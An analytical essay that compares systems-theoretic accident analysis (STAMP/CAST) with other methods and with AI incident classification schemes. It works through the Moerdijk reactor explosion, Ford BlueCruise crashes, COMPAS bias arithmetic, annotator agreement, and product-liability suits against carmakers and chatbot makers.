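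The analyst first assembles the basic facts: the system and its boundary, the loss, the hazard, the constraints that should have prevented it, the events, and what happened to the equipment. Workers at Moerdijk were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst pellets. They warmed it with a liquid called ethylbenzene, which reacted with the pellets and produced gas. An automatic system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded even though all the safety equipment had worked as designed.

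The second step is to draw the existing control structure. At Moerdijk it ran from the reactor and its safety equipment through the automatic controls and the operators to Shell's managers and the Dutch regulators.

In the third step, the analyst examines each part of that structure. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list what to report for each one: its responsibilities for safety, its unsafe control actions, the circumstances that explain them, and the flaws in its process model. The last two explain actions by the Moerdijk operators that might otherwise look careless. The operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot, and they did not respond to alarms. Nobody had trained them to start up the plant, and they expected alarms during a restart. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the reactor was warming too slowly. Like the plant's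 designers, they also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst.

The fourth step is to look for problems that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication, cost pressure or changes that nobody reviewed. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the test. Similar incidents had happened at other Shell plants without causing an explosion. The regulators, who had limited resources, mostly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper.

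Finally, the analyst recommends changes to the control structure, assigns someone to make each one, and sets up a way to check whether it worked. For Moerdijk, Leveson suggests a routine check for changes in the catalyst, which would have shown Shell that an old assumption no longer held.

A root cause analysis of the same explosion might end with "operators overheated the reactor" or "catalyst reacted with ethylbenzene". CAST produces an explanation for each controller and a list of unanswered questions. Leveson worked from the Dutch Safety Board's report. She praises it, but it did not explain why the automatic controls gave the operators so little help during a restart. An investigator using CAST from the beginning could have asked the designers about this.

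The result of the Moerdijk analysis is harder to store in a database than a label like "unsafe interaction", which can be counted, because the analysis doesn't give a single answer. A database could record the control structure and the unsafe control actions as separate entries, but its staff would need far more information than a news story usually contains.

### Comparisons with other methods

STAMP is one of several methods for analysing accidents that consider more than component failure. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident* (2019) lists four systems methods that researchers have used widely since the turn of the century: STAMP with CAST, AcciMap, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine.

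The reactor accident is a convenient example for comparing the methods. The last column of this table is illustrative and does not come from published analyses.

| Method | How it organises an accident | What it would probably bring out in the reactor case |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss cheese model | Safeguards with holes that line up | The fault instruction and the cooling system as weak safeguards |
| HFACS | Fixed categories for unsafe acts, working conditions, supervision and the organisation | The engineers' instruction, as an organisational weakness |
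| AcciMap | Causes at several levels, joined by arrows | A line from the company's instruction down to the low flow of water |
| CAST | Controllers, commands, feedback and process models | The increase in water that stopped too soon, and the missing constraint on cooling |

A good analyst could find the bad instruction with any of these. HFACS's fixed categories are easy to count, but they cover people and organisations much better than software. AcciMap is closest to CAST in scope. Read's *Why do work systems fail* sets out levels like AcciMap's, from governments and regulators through companies, supervisors and workers to equipment. It discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's sensors had identified the pedestrian, but safety systems had been disabled. An AcciMap would place the decision to disable them at the company level and the human monitor's lapse further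 down. An analyst using CAST would also ask what the monitor knew about the disabled systems and how the company expected one person to make up for them.

There is little direct evidence on what STAMP finds that other methods miss. The best comparison Leveson cites is of hazard analyses at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert team used HAZOP, a standard method in which engineers go through a design and ask what would happen if, for example, a pipe had no flow. The team recommended 436 actions but missed the need for a gas supply valve to close whenever one of the plant's units shut down. This gap later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, unaware of the fire, then applied STPA using only information from before the plant opened. It identified the problem and a remedy that would have prevented the accident.

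The STPA team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time. If "time" means working time per person, STPA took less than a quarter of the labour. It also found gaps in the automation, in the feedback to operators and in assumptions about how people would behave.

This is impressive, but the comparison favored STPA. Researchers could use this plant as a test because it had suffered an accident that HAZOP had missed, so HAZOP was bound to do badly on the most important point. A fair comparison would include plants where something went wrong after STPA had been used. Leveson also doesn't report how many recommendations STPA produced in total, so readers can't tell how many were unnecessary. She acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist and that the published ones have weaknesses, including STPA teams with little experience.

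The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried CAST on two real events that had already been officially investigated. *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes seminars and workshops in which groups of two to five people applied CAST and then compared their results with the official reports. Most of their findings were missing from those reports, including the reasons for unsafe human actions and engineers' mistaken assumptions.

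Everyone who answered the survey said that CAST would help the NRC do its job. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the participants had chosen to come and Thomas, who taught them, is a co-author of the *STPA Handbook*. The comparison was also one-sided, because Thomas and colleagues list what CAST added but not what the official investigators found and the groups missed.

The trial is more informative about training. Reading and lectures were not enough, and participants needed to practise on real cases with an expert's help. About a third of them missed some sessions, and several of those got confused as a result. Some specialists struggled to stay at the right level of detail. Teams of about four or more gave the most consistent results, though separate teams might still disagree about the same accident. Even after the training, Thomas and colleagues did not consider the participants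 skilled practitioners.

### Objections to STAMP

Cost is the most practical objection. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA analysis of the reliability of a service. They found defects that, if the company had known about them earlier, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. For Google that was cheap. But if "part-time" means half-time, the work took

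2 × 0.5 × 5 = 5

person-months. The AI Incident Database held about 330 incidents in early 2023. If a CAST analysis of each one took as much work, the total would be 1,650 person-months, or nearly 140 years for one person.

Leveson replies that companies in other industries have found STPA cheaper than the standard methods once their staff have learned it, though she adds that the process industry still needs such comparisons. Others reply that nobody should try to analyse everything. Entropic Thoughts, a blog that recommends CAST to software engineers, argues that shallow analyses tend only to cover up symptoms, so a few deep ones teach more. That seems right for an organisation that wants to improve its own systems, but it doesn't help a regulator who needs to know how common a problem is.

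Critics can also apply Leveson's complaint about event chains to CAST. She says that an investigator's choice of where to stop is arbitrary, but CAST begins by asking the analyst to draw a boundary around the system. An analyst who draws it at the factory gate will find no fault with the regulator. Her answer is that a control structure at least gives a reason for including people, which is that they had some responsibility for enforcing the constraint. The diagram also shows the boundary, so others can challenge it. But the analyst still chooses where to draw it, and a company that analyses its own accident has an interest in leaving out the higher levels of control.

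Hindsight is a problem for every method. Once a reactor has overheated, anyone can see that it needed a rule about cooling water. Analysts using CAST ask why each person's actions made sense at the time, and Leveson's handbook warns them to watch for phrases such as "should have" and "if only", according to Ecosyste.ms. These precautions protect operators from hindsight better than they protect designers and managers, because an analyst looking for a missing constraint can always think of one afterwards. Hindsight is less of a problem for STPA, and the fertiliser study is useful partly because the second team did not know what had happened.

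A related worry is that if every accident shows that control was inadequate, no accident could ever count against STAMP. Leveson could accept this, because she asks people to judge an accident model by its usefulness. But then she needs evidence that STAMP is useful. The most important evidence would be that organisations that use it have fewer accidents than similar ones that don't, and nobody has shown this. She reports that experience in aviation, defence and the car industry shows it to be much more effective, and says that scientific evaluation in the process industry is only beginning. Serious accidents are rare, which makes it difficult to compare accident rates for any method, including HAZOP.

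Perrow's objection that safeguards add complexity has some force against STAMP, because STAMP analyses tend to recommend more controls. Dulac and colleagues argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents* that engineers can prevent whole classes of accidents without predicting every scenario. The reactor case supports their argument, because a rule against adding catalyst until the cooling is adequate would have worked whether the alarm came from a gearbox, a pump or a faulty sensor. The rule also requires no additional equipment.

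### Kroll and colleagues on AI

Kroll and colleagues apply this tradition to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The title refers to the area under the curve, a common score for a model's accuracy, and to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book attacking the American car industry for blaming crashes on drivers and roads. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat safety as a property of the model. They define an AI system to include its data, software and users, as well as the developer's review process, its incentives and how it buys and sells technology.

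They draw six lessons from past disasters, and they believe the AI industry has not learned them. One is that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. The other five concern organisations that misjudge risks, reward the wrong things, rush constantly, suppress bad news, or push responsibility onto operators and users. Their example of suppressed news is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk staff ran a test showing that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, and the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model in response. It collapsed about two and a half years later. In STAMP's terms, the managers received accurate feedback and removed it by changing the process model.

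Developers often add filters to a chatbot or use a second model to check its answers. Kroll and colleagues treat these as additional components, with the same limits as good test scores. They ask what use a safety test is if a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it. An analyst using STAMP would treat the test as feedback and ask who receives the result and whether that person has the authority to stop a release.

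Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that software changes too fast for this kind of discipline. Large internet companies already practise site reliability engineering, in which managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have. If the service exceeds that limit, the engineers can delay new features. Kroll and colleagues think this works because leaders commit to the limit before they are under pressure to launch. They admit that it suits problems such as lost data, which the company wants to avoid anyway, and that outside regulation may be necessary where safety conflicts with profit.

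They side with Leveson on Perrow's objection, holding that added controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. Controls that people add later, and that gradually stop matching the real system, may well make things worse.

Kroll and colleagues question whether STAMP in its present form suits AI systems that engineers specify through examples instead of rules. An analyst could trace the unsafe control action at the English reactor to one instruction, and could similarly trace the healthcare model's harm to its developers' decision to predict costs. But if a model has picked up a harmful pattern from millions of examples, there may be no instruction to find. The analyst can still ask who chose the data, who tested the result and who could have withdrawn the model, though the answers may not explain why the model behaved as it did.

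Accepted error rates are another difficulty for STAMP. Kroll and colleagues define a safety claim as one that covers every foreseen state of the system, while a benefits agency that accepts a 1% error rate knows that some valid applications will be refused. The model can't satisfy a constraint against wrongful refusals on its own, so it needs an outside control, such as a quick appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. STAMP is quite good at showing whether such a control exists, but it is less helpful for deciding how many errors to tolerate, because Leveson defines risk by the strength of the controls, not the probability of harm.

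Kroll and colleagues also worry that translating social harms into engineering language will lose part of what matters about them. An analyst could write "the schedule must not change at short notice" as a constraint on Starbucks' software, but this would capture only some of what unstable hours do to a family. They warn that a more detailed analysis can be more misleading, because people may assume that a system that passes it is safe, when the analysis covers only what the analysts chose to include.

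## One crash described by each method, and whether analysts agree

Shortly after 3 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stopped car at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia, and two people died. The Ford's driver was drunk and probably looking at her phone, and neither she nor the Ford braked.

The NTSB established far more about this crash than anyone knows about most AI incidents. All the schemes can draw on the same detailed evidence, so any differences between their records probably come from the schemes themselves. The records in the table are our own illustrative codings, based on the NTSB's report. Only the last row summarises an official finding.

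| Scheme | Record of the crash | What a reader could repair |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: driver assistance. Methods: sensor fusion, gaze tracking. Failure causes: missed detection (known), misread gaze (potential) | The sensors and the software that interprets them |
| CSET's harm framework | Tangible harm; two people killed and one injured; a clear link to the technology; a person could override it | Nothing specific |
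| Hoffmann's mechanisms | AI failure; failure of human oversight | The car's performance, or its way of keeping drivers attentive |
| MIT's causal taxonomy | Human or AI; unintentional; after deployment | Nothing specific |
| NTSB's probable cause | Driver did not respond because of alcohol and distraction; her speed and Ford's poor integration of speed control contributed | Drunk driving, phone use and the speed control |

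GMF's annotators can create their own labels, so the names in the first row are plausible but not official. Pittaras and McGregor want each label to be a short name for a general category, such as "Clustering" instead of "K-Means Clustering". Such names are easy to reuse, but they can hide a design decision. Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, even if it detected them. The label "Missed detection" suggests that the car needed better sensors, which alone would not have changed how the cruise control responded.

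The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* defines the fields that CSET's annotators fill in for each incident. Under its definitions, they should link the technology to the harm if the technology's behaviour bears directly on the harm and different behaviour might have prevented it. They also choose one of three levels of autonomy. BlueCruise belongs in the middle level, for systems that a person can observe and override in real time. But nobody was watching the road just before this crash, so an annotator who coded what happened rather than what Ford intended could choose the highest level, for systems that run without simultaneous human oversight.

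Hoffmann mentions driver-assistance crashes under both AI failures and failures of human oversight, and she allows an incident to have several mechanisms. The choice of label matters because, as she points out, performance standards and testing can reduce AI failures but do not overcome the limits of human oversight. Both labels fit the Philadelphia crash, but imperfectly. Hoffmann describes AI failures as generally unexpected by the developer and the user, yet Ford would not have expected the braking system to cope with such conditions.

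An analyst could also classify the crash as integration harm, because BlueCruise made no allowance for the work zone it was in. The NTSB's wording might encourage this for the wrong reason, since it criticised Ford's "inadequate integration" of two systems inside the car, while CSET's term concerns how well a system suits its setting. "Misuse" causes similar confusion. The NTSB applied it to a driver who relied on the automation while distracted, but Hoffmann's category covers only people who mean to do harm. A researcher who searched several databases for "integration" or "misuse" would collect cases with little in common.

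MIT's taxonomy requires the annotator to say whether a human or an AI was responsible. Most people would probably choose the human because of the order of the NTSB's statement. The resulting record could describe any crash in which a driver made a mistake while an AI system was switched on.

A database that recorded only equipment failures might omit the crash. Ford's spokesperson said the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA. The NTSB did rule out the car's mechanical condition as a factor, but it also listed several deficiencies in how Ford had designed the system. Someone who read only the spokesperson's statement would not know that anything in the car needed fixing.

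### What a CAST analysis adds

A CAST analyst would examine everyone and everything that was supposed to control the car's speed or keep the driver attentive. This table is a sketch covering five of those controllers. A full analysis would include interviews with the people who made the decisions.

| Controller | Unsafe action | What helps to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Did not brake or steer away | She was drunk and probably using her phone, and she later told police she had been going no faster than 64 mph |
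| Driver monitoring | Gave no alert in the final seconds | Its camera could not see a phone held above the steering wheel, so the software classed her gaze as on the road |
| Speed control | Held 71–72 mph in a 45 mph zone | The speed-limit system was probably off, and BlueCruise did not slow down for roadworks |
| Ford | Let drivers go hands-free at up to 80 mph without the speed-limit system | The car had done well in safety tests, but none with a stopped car went much above 50 mph; no federal guidelines covered such designs |
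| NHTSA | Had set no standard for driver monitoring | It was still doing research, and its reports of crashes were incomplete |

The controllers also affected one another. The car alerted the driver to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash, and three seconds later recorded that she was doing so. The NTSB thinks she probably held her phone where she did to avoid more alerts, which would mean she had learned where the camera could not see.

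Ford has another feature that detects drowsiness and lack of alertness from variations in a driver's steering. It works only when the driver is steering, and the camera system was not designed to detect drowsiness or impairment. Switching to hands-free mode therefore removed a check that might have detected the driver's condition. A search for a broken part would miss this kind of interaction, because both features may have worked as Ford intended.

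Information about crashes was also slow to reach the people who could change the design. Ford learned of this one a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. It had learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an online forum. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents involving partial automation to NHTSA, 16 of which it had heard about from drivers or their representatives. Only two entries list the car's own data link as the source, and in one of them the driver had reported the crash. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require cars to notify their manufacturers of such crashes automatically, a fix that none of the records in the first table would have suggested to a reader.

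The CAST table leaves out the NTSB's criticism that NHTSA missed the legal deadline for a rule on technology to stop impaired driving. The deadline fell in November 2024, eight months after the crash, so missing it cannot have contributed. Analysts can easily mistake such later failures for causes when an investigation lists everything a regulator has failed to do.

Another analyst might reasonably choose different controllers. Ford's map, which came from another company, still gave the speed limit as 55 mph. An analyst could add the map supplier and the state transport department, and ask how news of a temporary limit was supposed to reach the car. Depending on the answers, this may improve the analysis or only make it longer.

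### Whether annotators agree

If two people coded this crash from the same evidence, one might record only an AI failure and the other only a failure of human oversight. It is hard to say how often this happens, because Pittaras and McGregor give no rate of agreement for GMF and Hoffmann gives none for her mechanisms. Hoffmann's count of 89 AI failures in 200 incidents comes from her own analysis.

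CSET has done more to ensure that its harm framework is applied consistently. Two annotators classify each incident independently, others review their work, and CSET checks a random selection before publication. The AI Incident Database describes this procedure as rigorous but warns that mistakes happen, and it gives no rate of agreement either. The database appears to keep each annotator's answers separately, so an outsider may be able to calculate the rate.

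Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that CSET reduced the variation between annotators by refining its definitions, examples and procedures. They add that CSET could not eliminate it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experiences to the work. They do not say how much remained.

In the pilot of MIT's taxonomy, language models matched the settled answers better than the two experts had matched each other. This suggests that people disagree fairly often even on simple questions, but the pilot covered only ten incidents, which is too few to give a reliable rate.

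A percentage of agreement can also mislead, because people will agree on some answers by chance. Suppose that two annotators code 100 incidents, and each marks 95 of them "after deployment" and 5 "before deployment". If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on about

(0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 90.5%

of the incidents. Now suppose that they actually agree on 92. A common way to correct for chance is a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it is

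(0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.16.

So 92% agreement would be poor evidence that the annotators applied the category in the same way. This matters for MIT's taxonomy because nearly all the incidents it covers arose after deployment.

Measuring agreement on GMF would not cost much. Pittaras and McGregor estimate that labelling an incident takes 20 to 30 minutes when the annotator also has to create labels, but only 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels exist. At five minutes each, two people could both label 100 incidents in

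2 × 100 × 5 = 1,000 minutes,

or about 17 hours of work in total. They would have to work without seeing each other's answers. Pittaras and McGregor planned to show new annotators the labels that others had chosen, so that they would consider different points of view. That may well improve the labels, but it would make agreement look higher than it is, since people who have seen an answer are more likely to give it themselves.

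Agreement is harder to define for longer analyses. HFACS has fixed categories, so researchers can compare analysts' choices much as they would for GMF. But two CAST teams might draw different control structures and still recommend the same repair. Thomas and colleagues accepted that CAST teams might disagree about the same accident. The most useful test would give several teams the same evidence and compare their recommendations, because people act on them.

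The NTSB adopts a single statement of probable cause, which doesn't show how often separate investigators would have reached the same one. The closest thing to a comparison is the Williston crash, where NHTSA and the NTSB judged the same facts by different standards and reached different conclusions about the car's design.

### Cases that editors dispute

Before classifying incidents, editors sometimes disagree about how many there are. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm began to affect decisions. The end of the harm is equally hard to date because some families' children went into foster care. An editor could record one incident for the whole scandal or one for each family, which would greatly change the total.

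Some harms may not be visible in any individual case. YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election result. Paeth and colleagues say it is unclear whether this directly harmed any particular viewer, but think it may have harmed society by polarising debate. Annotators who agree about what YouTube recommended could therefore disagree about whether the recommendations did harm.

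The AI Incident Database has proposed recording repeated events as "variants" of a known incident if they involve the same system, similar harms and the same causes. The two BlueCruise crashes show how difficult this is to apply. The cars were the same model with the same software, and both hit stationary vehicles at night. An editor who looked at the cars' behaviour might call the Philadelphia crash a variant of the one in San Antonio. But the NTSB gave the crashes different contributing factors, and an editor who relied on those factors might record two incidents. The number of incidents in the database can therefore depend on which explanation of the causes an editor uses.

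GMF has a similar difficulty with harm that occurs without a malfunction. Paeth and colleagues note that the database includes harms with no technical failing, and suggest that annotators need not apply GMF to them. That is sensible for cases such as a deepfake that works as its maker wanted, but analysts might dispute whether the Philadelphia crash involved a technical failing. If one annotator leaves the crash out of GMF and another includes it, comparing their labels will not reveal the disagreement.

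Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement among annotators as a sign that a system is opaque and its failures are hard to diagnose. That is probably often true, and in those cases better evidence would help, as when the NTSB's test with a parked car showed that the software could mistake a phone for the road. But it will not resolve a disagreement about what the system ought to have done.

### COMPAS and the choice of specification

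COMPAS is a score estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which American courts have used when setting bail and sentences. Hoffmann classes it as an AI failure on the basis of a 2016 analysis by ProPublica, a news organisation. ProPublica found that mistaken high-risk labels were nearly twice as common for Black defendants as for white ones, while mistaken low-risk labels were about twice as common for white defendants. After one defendant's sentence was reduced on appeal, the judge admitted that the score had influenced him towards a harsher sentence.

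Whether such a tool malfunctions depends on what its specification requires. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people and flags some of them as high risk. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 80% of those who reoffend. But half of Group A reoffends, compared with a fifth of Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
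| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

The tool meets a specification that requires flags to be equally reliable in both groups, because 80% of flagged people in each group reoffend. It fails a specification that requires people who will not reoffend to face the same risk of a false flag in both groups, because such people are four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B.

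This is not a programming error that someone could find and fix. Let *r* be the share of a group that reoffends. The tool correctly flags 0.8*r* of the group. Since one flag in five is wrong, there is one false flag for every four correct ones, which makes 0.2*r*. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is therefore

0.2*r* ÷ (1 − *r*).

With both 80% figures fixed, this share can be equal in the two groups only if they reoffend at the same rate.

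The developer could change the tool, but another measure would get worse. To bring Group A's rate of false flags down to 5%, the tool could wrongly flag only 25 of the 500 people who do not reoffend. If 80% of the people it flags must still be reoffenders, it could correctly flag only 100 of the group's 500 reoffenders. It would miss the other 400, while still catching 80% of reoffenders in Group B. A more accurate tool would reduce the conflict, but as long as the groups reoffend at different rates, only a tool with no false flags in either group would remove it.

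These numbers show that two careful analysts with the same data could disagree about whether a tool had malfunctioned. I would not be surprised if most disputes about biased scores were of this kind. The numbers are much tidier than the real ones, though, and do not establish which requirement COMPAS met.

 

Hoffmann's label is consistent with her own definition, which counts biased output as a failure even when nothing departed from a specification. But someone who reads "AI failure" in a database will probably assume that the software did something its buyers had ruled out. Hoffmann does not say what the courts had required of COMPAS. If they had required nothing about false flags, the unequal rates would be harm without malfunction under the definition used here, but they would be just as serious.

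The Ford's emergency braking raises the same problem, because the owner's manual and Ford's engineers set different expectations for it. If the only question is "Did the system malfunction?", annotators will answer inconsistently in both cases. They would do better to name the specification they used and say whether the system met it. They could then record that a risk score met a requirement for equally reliable flags but failed a requirement for equal rates of false flags.

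### Several labels for one incident

One response to disagreement is to let annotators give an incident several labels and state their confidence in each. For the Philadelphia crash, they might record a failure of human oversight as known, and both an AI failure and an integration harm as potential. An engineer looking for crashes with weak driver monitoring and a researcher interested in braking would then both find this one. With only one label, one of them would miss it.

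Paeth and colleagues value GMF's confidence tags because later reviewers can raise or lower them. Before the NTSB's test, an annotator could only have suspected that the driver monitoring system mistook looking at a phone for looking at the road. The test confirmed that limitation. It is still only probable that the driver was reading her phone at the time, so that claim should keep the weaker tag.

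The cost is that totals become harder to compare. Suppose that two teams code the same 100 crashes. One team gives an average of 1.2 causes per crash and records an AI failure in 40 of them. The other is more thorough, gives an average of 3.6 causes, and records an AI failure in 90. Measured as a share of crashes, AI failure is more than twice as common in the second team's data, at 90% against 40%. Measured as a share of all labels, it is less common:

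40 ÷ 120 = 33% for the first team, and 90 ÷ 360 = 25% for the second.

The number of recorded causes can change even when the crashes do not. This can happen within a single database too, because a long official report gives annotators more causes to find than two short news stories do. A rise in the average number of causes might mean only that investigations had improved.

Confidence tags do not solve this, since one annotator may tag as "known" what another tags as "potential". Analysts could instead ask annotators for percentages and check them against later investigations. If annotators say they are 70% sure that a driver was distracted, they should be right in about 70% of such cases. But this works only for questions that evidence can settle. Being 70% sure that the invented risk score malfunctioned would make little sense, because the numbers are all known and the only open question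 is which specification to use.

Multiple labels are still useful if people use them mainly to find cases, not to count them. For counting, a database could rely on a few fields that every annotator must fill in, such as the number of deaths, the type of system and whether a person was supposed to be supervising it. It could publish the rate of agreement for each field, corrected for chance, and exclude from its trend charts any field on which annotators often disagree. Annotators might often disagree about causes at first, in which case a chart of causes over time would partly reflect who labeled the cases.

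## Whether analysing the whole system weakens responsibility

The CAST sketch of the Philadelphia crash lists five controllers that did something unsafe, from a drunk driver to a federal regulator. Critics of whole-system analysis ask which of them is responsible for the two deaths. If the explanation includes all five, each can blame the others, and the families may have nobody to hold to account, however thorough the analysis.

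Helen Nissenbaum applied what philosophers call the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Large teams write programs, often on top of code from other companies, so a harmful decision may not be traceable to one person. Nissenbaum also criticized people for treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer. She wanted clearer standards of care and strict liability for consumer software, not a return to looking for a single culprit. Under strict liability, a producer pays for harm caused by a defect even if nobody there was careless.

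Defenders of system analysis think it is fairer than searching for a failed part, because that search so often ends at the person nearest the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology and its maker. The NTSB tends to list the driver first in a probable cause, which can have the same effect.

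The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 fits her idea fairly well. The NTSB found that the operator had been looking at her phone, and it named Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. However, the operator could have braked if she had been watching, and Uber also bore some of the consequences, settling with the victim's family within two weeks of the crash.

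A list of everyone who contributed to a harm does not establish what each of them owed the victims. The Philadelphia driver had a duty to stay sober and watch the road, and Ford had a duty to allow for drivers who don't. Neither duty reduces the other. CAST can make such duties clearer, since the analyst has to write down what each controller was supposed to do. But Leveson also calls blame the enemy of safety, and an analysis that explains why every decision made sense at the time can read like a set of excuses, so a company might be glad to publish one about itself.

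### Whether protection from blame makes people talk

Defenders also argue that investigators learn more when people can admit mistakes safely. Some of the best-known evidence comes from Danish air traffic control. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made controllers' reports of their own mistakes confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Naviair, which runs the service, received more than 900 reports in the following year, up from about 15 in the year before the law.

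The same law made it an offence not to report, so nobody can tell how much of this huge increase came from the protection and how much from the new duty. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or substance abuse. The Danish figures are therefore good evidence about near misses but much weaker evidence about fatal accidents, where people have more to lose by talking.

Who gets the protection also matters. An engineer who reports a dangerous design may fear dismissal, while the employer fears lawsuits. A rule could protect the engineer and leave the company fully liable. Arguments for a "no-blame" approach often start with the frightened employee, but a company can use them to seek protection for itself.

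### How American law treats a product that works as designed

American courts have dealt for decades with products that cause harm without malfunctioning. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that writes influential summaries of the law, set out three kinds of defect in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The examples in this table are illustrations, not court findings.

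| Kind of defect | What makes the product defective | Does it have to malfunction? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | It departs from its intended design | Yes | The factory fits a car's driver-monitoring camera at the wrong angle |
| Design defect | It matches its design, but a reasonable alternative would have been safer | No | A 0.2-second glance at the road resets the distraction timer |
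| Inadequate warning | The maker left out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk | No | The manual omits the speed above which cruise control ignores stationary vehicles |

Software rarely falls into the first category, because every copy of a program is normally the same, and if one copy is dangerous, the others are too. Most claims about AI products therefore concern design or warnings.

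Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under one, the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. This test works well when everyday experience is enough to judge the product, but badly for something like the confidence scale in Ford's emergency braking, which few drivers know exists.

Under the risk-utility test, the court compares the risks of a design with its benefits, usually by looking at a safer alternative. Suppose a carmaker sells 400,000 cars, and a better distraction timer would cost $25 per car, or $10 million in total. If the timer would prevent four deaths over the life of the cars, and the court values each at $10 million, then leaving it out saves $10 million and causes $40 million of harm. Jurors don't follow this formula, and they would also consider drawbacks, such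 as drivers who find the alerts so annoying that they turn the system off. But the comparison doesn't include the maker's specification, so the cheaper timer could work as specified in all 400,000 cars and still be a defect.

States differ on who bears the burden of proof. In California, if the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, a rule the state's supreme court established in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). The rule suits AI cases because the maker has the test results and knows which alternatives it rejected.

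A Florida case against Tesla shows how a court can divide responsibility. In April 2019 a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The judge dismissed the claim of a manufacturing defect but let a jury decide on design and warnings. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

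0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million,

and it added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

So a court can hear that several parties contributed and still make one of them pay a definite amount. The percentages are less exact than they look, because jurors have no way to measure a share of responsibility and another jury could have chosen 20% or 50% on the same evidence. This weakens the answer to the critics, but it is a smaller problem than nobody paying.

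Product liability is much less useful for other harms discussed here, because it mainly covers injury and property damage. Starbucks' baristas, for example, lost predictable pay, but they could not have sued the maker of the scheduling software for a design defect over that loss.

### The suits over chatbots

People have brought design-defect claims against chatbot makers. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI companion app, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others,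 so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

Conway's distinction between design and expression is hard to apply. Developers shape what a chatbot tends to say through training, so a pattern of harmful replies is partly design and partly expression. Her ruling also came early in the case, and it let the claims continue without deciding whether they were true.

OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025 over the design of ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. On the day of the suit, the company acknowledged in a statement that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Classifying the incident by whether a component malfunctioned would require deciding whether this weakening departed from the specification or was a known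 limit that OpenAI had accepted. A court applying the design-defect tests can leave that question open and consider whether a safer design was available. As in recall law, foreseeable misuse does not automatically excuse the maker.

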